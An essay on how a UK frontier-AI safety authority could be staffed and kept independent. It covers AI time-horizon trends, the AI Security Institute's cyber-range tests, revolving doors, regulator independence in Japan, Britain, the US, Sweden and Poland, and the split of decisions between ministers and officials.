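A prime minister can replace a minister in an afternoon, so the delay comes from the time the new minister needs to learn the subject. DSIT had three secretaries of state in its three and a half years, not counting maternity cover. At the present rate of progress, the length of task models can handle would grow about 15-fold during an average tenure.

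The Online Safety Act illustrates how long regulation takes. Ofcom, the regulator, had to consult on detailed codes before companies had duties to follow. New laws take longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025.

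But rules can be made quickly. The regulations that imposed England's first Covid lockdown took effect on 26 March 2020, three days after the prime minister announced it, because an older public health act let ministers make urgent rules first and seek parliament's approval afterwards. A government that wanted quick rules for AI would need a similar act in place before the emergency. Emergency powers would not speed up the hiring of specialists such as biologists who understand language models.

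*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error of that size in the 3.6-month estimate would put yearly growth somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold, which would make no difference to a regulator. The time horizons themselves are less certain. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time ordinarily differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

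Equal multiples in AI time horizons may not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily, so the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent growth is therefore more impressive than growth by the same multiple a few years ago.

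METR has also had trouble keeping its measure up to date. In May 2026 it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and by November it was using new ones. A regulator that wrote a 16-hour limit into law that spring would have been unable by autumn to measure reliably whether a model had exceeded it.

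### Why task length is not danger

Such a limit would be a mistake anyway, because task length does not measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A one-minute answer that corrects the mistake stopping someone from making a virus could be more dangerous than a 27-hour task such as rebuilding an accounting system. Danger depends on the subject, whether the model's safeguards hold, who has the model and how well the victims can defend themselves.

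The 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold for many dangers. A hospital that relies on a model for dosing wants it to be right nearly every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success. With a 10% chance per attempt, twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time, but real attempts are less independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group, so a regulator would want to know which dangerous tasks were in that group.

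AISI's hacking tests measure a danger more directly. They use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many recommended cyber defence practices, and the builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

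The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber test the first time the institute tried them on it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices an attacker could afford many attempts.

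The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions matter more for predicting what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra than for judging what the model could do if someone stole it or got around its safeguards.

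The pattern of results may matter more to a regulator than the costs. METR's measure rises smoothly, but on Zero Energy one generation of models failed completely and the next succeeded every time. A rule that required reassessment after a set amount of growth in time horizon could easily have missed this jump. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer, so even the specialists who built it misjudged the pace.

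Zero Energy also shows AISI meeting the definition of expertise, at least in part. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its own safety framework. AISI checked this rating on a network that OpenAI had not designed, and the results supported it. But the testers needed a version of the model without safeguards before its release, which only OpenAI could supply. Confirming a company's warning about its own model is also easier than contradicting its reassurance, because a company has little reason to cooperate if the result might prevent a launch.

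### Hiring and paying specialists at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. AISI calls its design a "startup in the government". Its researchers have priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests, including Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

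The institute has also had to work around the normal hiring rules. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* described a pilot called Class Approvals, which lets the institute hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight. The article also listed remaining obstacles. Rigid promotion structures frustrate specialists, security clearance can shut out experts who have not lived in Britain for long, and name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' names to prevent bias, can make it harder to identify people with rare skills. In a field where a few hundred people know the subject well and know one another's work, an applicant's name is some of the best evidence of their skill.

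The other way to get around civil service rules is to pay specialists more. In 2025, AISI advertised research jobs with total pay of £65,000 to £145,000. Roughly half of this was a "technical talent allowance" on top of an ordinary civil service salary. By contrast, the Institute for Government found that pay in the senior civil service was still 24% lower in real terms than in 2010. Frontier AI companies can nevertheless pay experienced researchers several times AISI's maximum.

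Politics probably limits AISI's salaries more than money does. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their pay would come to £14.5 million a year, about 22% of the institute's £66 million budget. Doubling their pay would take another 22%, which would be painful but possible. But a government would have to defend paying a 28-year-old tester more than the permanent secretary. The case for doing so is fairly strong if the alternative is an authority that has to rely on companies' own claims.

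A sense of mission partly makes up for lower government salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that AISI had still brought top technical people into government, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the government must protect the institute's access to talent. Recruitment might be harder for a regulator than for a research institute, because some researchers who enjoy discovering what a model can do would not enjoy spending the next year on a company's appeal against the finding.

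### Staff turnover

The usual baseline for the cost of losing officials is *Moving On* (2019), a report by Tom Sasse and Emma Norris for the Institute for Government. They put the cost of high turnover in the civil service at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, or less than £200 for each official employed at the time. They were more concerned about losing people who knew why a project had taken the form it had, which the sum did not include.

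Total civil service turnover, which counts moves between departments as well as departures, fell from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% in 2024/25, according to the Institute for Government. But most of the fall came from fewer moves between departments, and the institute suspected that recruitment freezes had left people with fewer jobs to move to. It blamed the long-term turnover problem on many officials feeling they have to change jobs to get a pay rise. An AI safety authority could copy the digital profession, which lets strong performers earn more each year in the same role, and the Foreign Office, which sets minimum terms for some posts.

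AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate. If it lost technical staff at the rates of the wider civil service, 9 to 13 of every 100 would leave in a year. If each replacement took four months to recruit and another two to become useful, the institute would lose 4.5 to 6.5 person-years of work per 100 technical staff, or about 5% to 6% of its technical capacity, which is tolerable. At 25%, the health department's rate in 2023/24, when staff who had joined for the pandemic were moving on, it would lose an eighth. These estimates assume that all staff are interchangeable, but in a team of five virus specialists one departure may stop a line of work.

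Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025, and his responsibilities still included AISI, according to the government's page *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, succeeded him at AISI as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026, a month after AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, de Zoete became its permanent director and Nate Burnikell its chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

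Leung left her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office said she would become AISI's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. It promised a new adviser to the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer. Within about six weeks, AISI had gained a new director and lost its most senior technologist, in a year when the models it tested improved severalfold.

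The institute seems to have managed this. It published the Zero Energy results two months later, and the warning that reached Burnham in November came in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnikell's experience helps to explain why. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, records that he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce that grew into AISI, and later led its technical research and evaluation teams. That experience is valuable, but an authority with legal powers should not depend on one person for it.

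De Zoete took a less conventional route. He had been a special adviser to a Conservative minister and digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, before founding a technology company. In March 2026, a Labour government gave him a civil service post as AI and investment adviser (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Appointment on merit is supposed to allow this, though a future minister may find it harder to regard him as neutral.

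### Movement between regulator and industry

An authority that wants current knowledge of frontier models has to hire people from the companies that make them, and must expect to lose some of its staff to those companies. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before she joined AISI, where her colleagues tested OpenAI's models. Someone with that background knows which internal documents to ask for and which public claims a company wouldn't make in private. But a former employee may own shares in the company, hope to return to it, or find it hard to suspect old friends of wrongdoing.

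Research on other regulators supports both views. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, an American financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had generally been tougher in enforcement, apparently because toughness advertised their skill, though those based in Washington showed signs of the opposite. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

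Model testers are probably more like the patent examiners than the enforcement lawyers. Enforcement lawyers work on public cases against an opponent, so other people can see how hard they fight. An examiner makes many technical judgements alone, and hardly anyone would notice a generous one. A tester who stops looking for a weakness a day early is just as hard to detect. The authority could have a second tester repeat a sample of the work, and could require anyone negotiating for a job at a company to say so immediately and stop testing its models.

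The case of Matt Clifford raises the question of how much such rules can achieve, though it concerned a funding body and not a regulator. Clifford gave up the chair of ARIA after Onwurah objected to his new job at Anthropic, which she described in a House of Commons letter as a "global lobbying role". He had at first intended to hold both posts. Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2025.

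Most of the conditions in such cases require recusal, meaning that the person takes no part in decisions affecting the other employer. Recusal deals fairly well with biased decisions but much less well with access to information, because a chair who leaves the room for one item has still read the papers for the rest and knows which research the government thinks promising. Onwurah asked about this, and whether the government thought any conflict too serious for recusal to manage. Clifford resigned, so ministers never had to settle that question in his case. An AI safety authority should treat some conflicts as too serious for recusal, at least for the head, the board and anyone who signs off a model, because almost every important decision they took would affect an AI company or its competitors.

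People who leave for industry pose a different problem. Britain's rules on outside appointments can bar senior officials from lobbying the government for two years after they leave. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that period, so a tester's technical secrets would be almost worthless long before the ban ended. A six-month wait would protect most of them without deterring good applicants. Contacts keep their value longer. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that American lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients had been paying for the connection as much as for knowledge.

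A sensible rule would therefore impose a short wait on testers who leave and bar departing directors and political advisers from lobbying for much longer. The authority would still be exposed to the most ordinary kind of influence, which people can have without breaking any rule, because everyone in a small profession expects to work with everyone else again.

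## Independence from the minister

A regulator can come under pressure from its own minister as well as from companies. Operational independence is an authority's freedom to decide individual cases without instruction from a minister. The minister may still write the rules the regulator applies and set its budget, but only the regulator decides whether a particular company has broken the rules and what should happen next.

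### The parts of independence

A government can grant some parts of independence and keep others. The table shows four of them.

| Part | Little independence | Much independence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the head | The minister chooses the head and can dismiss them at any time | Parliament or a mixed panel chooses the head, who has a fixed term and can lose the post only for misconduct or incapacity |
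| Setting the budget | The minister decides each year, from the ministry's own money | Parliament votes the money directly, or companies pay a levy |
| Overruling a decision | The minister can reverse it, or has a power of direction, which is a legal power to order the body to act | Only a court can overturn it |
| Employing the staff | Staff belong to the ministry, which controls their pay and promotion | The regulator hires, pays and promotes its own staff |

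AISI has little independence on any of the four, because it is part of the Cabinet Office. This does limited harm while AISI only tests and advises. If parliament gave it the power to stop a model, a minister who disliked its decisions would have four ways to influence them.

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored the independence of 106 regulators in 17 European countries from 0 to 1 by averaging their scores under five headings: the head, the board, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and legal powers. An average can hide a serious weakness. A regulator with a perfect score on four headings and 0 for finances and organisation would get 0.8, close to the highest score in his data (0.83), although a ministry could cripple it by moving its inspectors elsewhere. American agencies are also hard to sort into independent and executive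 ones. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed them for features such as protection from dismissal and control over their own budgets, and found no single feature that all the supposedly independent ones shared.

All of this concerns independence in law, which can differ from how freely a regulator works in practice. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) judge a regulator's practical independence from politicians by such things as how partisan its appointments are and how often its staff move to and from politics, and they apply similar tests to its relations with the industry. They report Maggetti's comparison of 16 European regulators, in which independence in law explained only about 5% of the differences in how independent the regulators were from politicians in practice. Germany's financial regulator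 was more independent than its statute suggested, and Sweden's was less.

The two researchers concluded that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, but Maggetti's sample was too small to rule out a strong link. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) used the appointments of regulators' chief executives as a sign of political influence, and found that legal independence did matter, as did the rule of law and the number of veto players. A veto player is a person or institution that must agree before policy can change, such as a coalition partner or a second chamber.

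Britain has a strong rule of law but few actors able to block a change in policy, and its ministers can put pressure on a regulator without changing the law. In January 2025 they pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, who chaired the competition regulator, because they wanted it to do more for economic growth. The interim chair they appointed, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The government did not overrule any of the regulator's decisions, but the regulator's staff would have understood what ministers wanted.

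### Why companies may not believe a minister's promise

The best-known argument for independence starts from an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government does not want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People suspect that it will protect any houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and the government ends up paying for the defences. Economists call the government's preferences time-inconsistent because they change once people have built.

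Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, applied this reasoning to regulation. He argued that a politician facing an election cannot make a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others have good reason to believe. Giving the decision to someone who does not face the election makes the promise more believable. An invented AI case shows the steps:

1. A minister announces that no model may go on sale if it fails a safety test.
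2. A company has to decide early in development whether to spend £100 million on safeguards. Without them the model will fail, and a blocked release would cost the company £400 million. The safeguards are worth buying only if the company thinks the chance of a block is above 25%.
3. Suppose the company skips them, and the model fails the test six months before an election. Blocking it would do the minister 6 units of political damage through lost jobs and bad headlines.
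4. Allowing the release carries a 10% chance of an accident that would do the minister 40 units of damage, which is 4 on average. The minister allows it, because 4 is less than 6.
5. The company can work this out in advance. It puts the chance of a block well below 25% and does not buy the safeguards.

If the company had believed the promise, it would have bought the safeguards and the minister would have faced neither kind of damage. An official with a secure post might suffer only 1 unit of damage from the quarrel. The official would block the model because 1 is less than 4, and the company would know this.

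The result depends on how much an accident would hurt the minister. If the damage were 80 units, the average would rise to 8 and the minister would keep the promise without any help. So the argument for independence is weakest where harm would follow quickly and people could easily trace it to the decision. But with many of the dangers of frontier models, the minister may have left office before any harm appears.

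The argument for independence has mostly persuaded governments in industries that needed investors. A company that has built a power station cannot move it, so it wants assurance that ministers will not force down its prices later. Gilardi found that regulators of electricity and telecoms were about twice as independent as those for food safety, medicines and the environment. He thought governments were under less pressure to make credible promises in safety regulation, where the aim is to protect consumers. Majone, however, had argued that the problem was general.

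AI safety seems closer to Majone's view, but for a different reason from electricity. Investors feared that ministers would be too hard on power companies, whereas the worry about AI is that ministers will be too soft. AI companies therefore have less reason to ask for an independent regulator. The main exception is a careful company whose spending on safeguards puts it at a disadvantage against competitors that expect to get away with skipping them.

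Gilardi gives two less noble reasons why governments create independent regulators. They can shift the blame when regulation fails, and they can protect a policy from the next government, which appeals most to politicians who expect to lose office and not return soon. Some people want this protection for better reasons. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP asked a witness how to shield AI oversight from political cycles, since the post of AI minister was new and might change or disappear with the cabinet. Legal independence offers only partial protection, because a new majority can repeal the law, and in Britain it can usually do so easily.

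### The democratic objection

Independence from the minister blocks good instructions as well as bad ones. If a minister cannot tell the regulator to release a model that would help cancer patients, voters who want it released have nobody to press. An independent regulator may also become too strict, because it is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for useful products. Or it may grow too close to the companies it meets every week, and in either case voters cannot vote its head out.

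Majone offers one defence of independence, arguing that independent bodies should handle questions of efficiency, where a good decision can leave nearly everyone better off, while elected politicians should keep decisions that take from some people and give to others. Releasing a risky AI model benefits the company and its customers but spreads the danger over everyone, including people who never use it. By Majone's test, politicians should therefore choose the risk threshold, so his argument supports less independence for an AI regulator than it might seem to.

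Another reply is that voters may want a government to bind itself. Someone who votes for strict AI rules gains little if a minister waives them for one company after a private meeting. But voters can change their minds for good reasons, and an irrevocable rule would prevent the government from responding. A sensible compromise is to let the minister publicly change the rule for every company but not exempt individual ones. The Bank of England has worked in a similar way since 1997. The chancellor sets the inflation target and answers for it, while a committee at the Bank sets interest rates.

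Defenders also point out that independent regulators still have to explain themselves to courts and parliamentary committees. This scrutiny does not fully replace elections, because courts mainly check whether a decision was lawful, and a committee can embarrass a regulator but usually cannot replace its head. But the democratic objection is much weaker against a regulator that only applies a threshold set by politicians.

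### Ministries that promoted and policed the same industry

A minister has more reason to relax a rule if the ministry is also responsible for the industry's growth. Official inquiries examined this arrangement after three disasters and did not all reach the same conclusion.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which in 2012 called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. They had earlier told power companies not to worry about a long blackout,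 and had asked the companies to write the justification for that advice.

The commission thought the agency's position inside the economy ministry had made matters worse. It also blamed the regulators' own conviction that Japanese plants were safe, which made new rules look like an admission of past error. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the agency in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's approval. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, and the law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor.

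In Britain the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety. Vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. Ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

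The BSE inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in 2000. It found that the government had not lied, that it had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. The main mistake was a campaign of reassurance by officials and ministers who feared a public panic. These findings count against treating BSE as a simple case of a ministry betraying the public. Even so, few people were willing to trust the ministry on food again. The Food Standards Agency, a department without a minister, took over food safety in April 2000, before the inquiry had finished, and the government abolished the ministry the following year.

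The American case was mostly a conflict between revenue and safety. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety on their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. President Obama's commission of inquiry mainly blamed the companies' management, but it also found that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight and that the service had too few engineers trained to check what companies proposed. Industry and sceptical political appointees had repeatedly delayed tougher rules.

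By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the service into three offices, for leasing, revenue and safety. The commission had wanted a safety agency whose director served a fixed term, to protect the post from political interference. Congress did not create one, so the safety and leasing offices still answered to the same secretary.

Separating regulation from promotion does not always work. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Many of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. An inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the regulator had kept some of the old commission's promotional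 outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

Kemeny's commission wanted to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission less independent. It thought that nobody was in charge, and it proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Carter kept the commissioners but strengthened their chair. Congress also changed the Federal Aviation Administration's legal position in 1996, when it ended the agency's formal duty to promote air travel, but the agency still failed over the 737 MAX two decades later. Neither regulator gained the knowledge it lacked from the change in its legal position.

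### Sweden's constitutional rule

Sweden protects individual decisions without creating special independent regulators. Its ministries are small, and several hundred agencies do most of the government's work. Under chapter 12, article 2 of the Instrument of Government, the main part of the constitution, no public authority may determine how an agency decides a particular case that involves exercising public power over a person or company, or applying a law. The ban covers parliament as well as ministers. Swedes call a breach *ministerstyre*, or ministerial rule, and a parliamentary committee investigates ministers it suspects of one.

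In Sweden, the government makes decisions as a cabinet, so a single minister normally cannot give an agency orders. The cabinet still has a good deal of control over agencies. It issues regulations, sends each agency annual instructions about its goals and money, and appoints its director-general, usually for six years. Sweden protects an agency's decisions almost completely but leaves its budget and appointments to politicians. A government that disliked an AI agency's verdicts could not reverse them, but it could use the budget to cut the number of testers.

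A rule against ministers intervening in individual cases can also make them too passive. During the Covid pandemic, the Swedish government relied heavily on its Public Health Agency. The official commission on the pandemic found in 2022 that the government had depended too one-sidedly on the agency and should have taken the lead. The constitution allowed it to do so, because national restrictions are general rules and not individual cases, but ministers had become used to deferring to the agency.

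Sweden also lets parliament reserve exceptional decisions for the cabinet. In January 2022 the cabinet approved a permanent store for used nuclear fuel at Forsmark, after hearing from the nuclear safety regulator and a court. An AI law could likewise leave ordinary decisions about models to an agency and name in advance the few kinds of decision reserved for the cabinet.

### Canada's advice and Poland's commission

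Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works mainly on AI safety, warned Canadian MPs about the arrangement that had caused trouble in Japan and the United States. Canada's industry department is meant to help the economy grow through technology. Bengio said that governing AI also involves harms, national security and foreign affairs, and that the regulator would be healthier if it "isn't under a single particular ministry", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He added that he did not know how best to arrange this.

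Sam Andrey, a technology policy researcher, told the same committee that the regulator in a proposed AI law was too deeply embedded in the department. He suggested that parliament could appoint the regulator's head, or at least the cabinet should, since even that would bring some rules and accountability (openparliament.ca). The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

Bengio's advice is about independence from a ministry with one mission, not from ministers in general. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office partly meets it, since that department does not exist to promote an industry. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also works for the business department, which has a growth brief, so the conflict Bengio described may now arise within one person's job.

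Poland has tried to combine an independent commission with a ministry's staff. The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have enforcement authorities that use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025, *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*). Most countries are dividing the work among existing regulators, but Poland created a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. The commission mainly supervises AI systems on the Polish market, while the European Commission's AI Office handles the developers of general-purpose models. The Polish commission is therefore not a frontier AI regulator, but it is a good test of how far a regulator can be independent in some respects and not in others.

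The commission's chair appears to have strong legal protection. Under the act that created the commission, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the lower house of parliament, the Sejm, appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent. The chair may serve at most two terms and may not belong to a political party. Parliament can remove the chair early only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a conflict of interest or a long illness, and disagreement over policy is not among them. These rules score roughly 0.5 to 0.7 out of 1 on Gilardi's scale for agency heads, depending on whether the ban on party membership counts as a formal requirement of independence. The commission also has two deputies and four members chosen by other regulators, and it decides by majority vote.

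The staff are much less protected. Employees of the digital ministry run the commission's office and carry out its inspections. The law declares them independent while they act for the commission, and only the commission can issue decisions on breaches. But they remain the ministry's employees, and the head of the ministry's civil service need only cooperate with the chair in managing them. The chair and deputies are paid from the digital minister's budget, although the law fixes their salaries by a formula. If the chair dies or loses the post early, the minister chooses which deputy takes over temporarily.

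Earlier drafts of the law gave the commission its own bureau, but the government dropped it after the finance ministry objected to the cost, according to *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026). The government had argued for a single commission partly because AI specialists were scarce and regulators would otherwise compete for them. Before parliament passed the law, Króliński observed that the ministry would administer the staff and budget of a body meant to oversee the ministry's own policy area.

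A company can ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the law applies to its product. If the commission does not reply within 30 days, or 60 in very complicated cases, the company's own view automatically becomes the official opinion. The commission can correct a mistake later, but a company cannot suffer for having relied on the opinion in the meantime. A ministry that understaffed the unit would therefore give companies the answers they wanted without a minister having to instruct anyone.

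The commission must also both enforce the AI Act and support the competitiveness of the economy, a double mission that caused trouble elsewhere. Its name covers both development and safety. The first chair comes from the ministry. Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, reported on 11 September that Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director there, was the only candidate so far. The day before, 22 civil society groups had asked for a list of candidates and a public hearing in an open appeal, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, 2026).

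Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reports that civil society groups asked Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence at a Senate hearing on 15 September. She presented the commission as more than a body for punishing companies and said innovation and safety were not a zero-sum game. Three days later the Sejm appointed her by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026), she had been responsible at the ministry for Poland's national language model and two publicly backed AI computing centres, and had earlier worked for Microsoft.

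Her experience is an advantage, because few people understand both AI and government. But she may have to judge projects she used to run, with inspectors who work for her former employer. The commission has held its first meeting and opened its online services, according to KRiBSI's website, so it does not yet have a record of decisions by which to judge its independence.

### Trump v. Slaughter

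The United States had long relied on another device, a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and she sued. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

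On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who leads an agency that uses it. The FTC uses executive power because it issues binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in federal court. This is a constitutional version of the democratic objection, in which the elected person who must be in control is the president.

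Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887, and that the constitution contains no provision about dismissing their members. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court had upheld the job protection of the bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". The court ruled narrowly for Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to dismiss, because the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

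The Slaughter ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections against dismissal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of bodies that deal with discrimination at work and unsafe products. An American AI safety commission that wrote and enforced rules for developers would almost certainly use executive power in the court's sense, and a new body would have no long historical tradition to rely on. The president could probably dismiss its members at will, and might be able to dismiss many of its senior staff too if the government put them in Schedule Policy/Career.

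Congress could still make political control slower and more visible. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including Senate approval of members, a quorum (a minimum number who must be present) and a requirement for more than a simple majority. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, the president's party could hold at most three, and any approval needed four votes. At least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree to each approval. The president could dismiss the members from outside the party, but the commission could then approve nothing.

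Whether that protects the public depends on whether companies can release models when the commission cannot act. If companies may release models unless the commission objects, a president who wants fewer restrictions can empty its seats, and every release goes ahead. If each release needs approval first, empty seats hold up the companies' products, so the companies will press the president to fill them. But requiring approval could also let one stubborn member or a slow Senate keep a safe and useful model off the market for months.

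## Dividing decisions between the minister and the officials

A minister with complete power over frontier models can relax a rule for one company, and a president who dislikes a safety commission can remove all its members. A government can reduce both risks by dividing regulatory decisions. Most of these decisions combine a finding about what a model can do with a judgement about how much danger to accept, and the government can make different people responsible for each.

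### The six tasks

The table separates the two kinds of question in each of the authority's tasks and suggests who should decide.

| Task | What specialists can find out | What somebody has to choose | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk thresholds | How likely an ability is to lead to serious harm | How much risk to accept, and in return for what | Minister, with parliament's approval |
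| Write rules | Which tests detect a danger, and what they cost | How heavy a burden to put on companies | Minister for the main duties, officials for test methods |
| Obtain access and test | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | When to stop looking | Officials |
| Investigate incidents | What happened and why | Very little | Officials, with legal protection from the minister |
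| Restrict or stop a model | Whether the model exceeds the threshold | Whether to make an exception | Officials, unless the minister publicly overrules them |
| Advise and deal with other countries | What the newest models can do | What to offer other governments | Officials advise, the minister negotiates |

Setting a threshold involves a value judgement, but much of the work is technical. Suppose a minister decides that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills over a thousand people. No test measures that directly, so officials must estimate it. If 200 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, it adds a chance of about 1.8 in 10,000 and fails. If only 100 people would try, it adds about 0.9 in 10,000 and passes. The number of would-be attackers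 is a guess, probably from the intelligence agencies, and whoever picks it has nearly as much influence as the minister. The minister should therefore approve and publish the main assumptions along with the threshold.

Britain has not yet defined acceptable harm from AI. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put this first in their list of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Some of this disagreement is factual. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes that researchers disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Better testing could narrow the factual disagreement, but ministers would still have to settle the rest.

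Rules are easier to divide. Parliament sets the main duties in acts, ministers make regulations under those acts, and regulators add guidance. An AI act could require developers to test for dangerous cyber abilities, regulations could set how long before a release developers must report the results, and officials could keep the list of acceptable tests, which will change most often.

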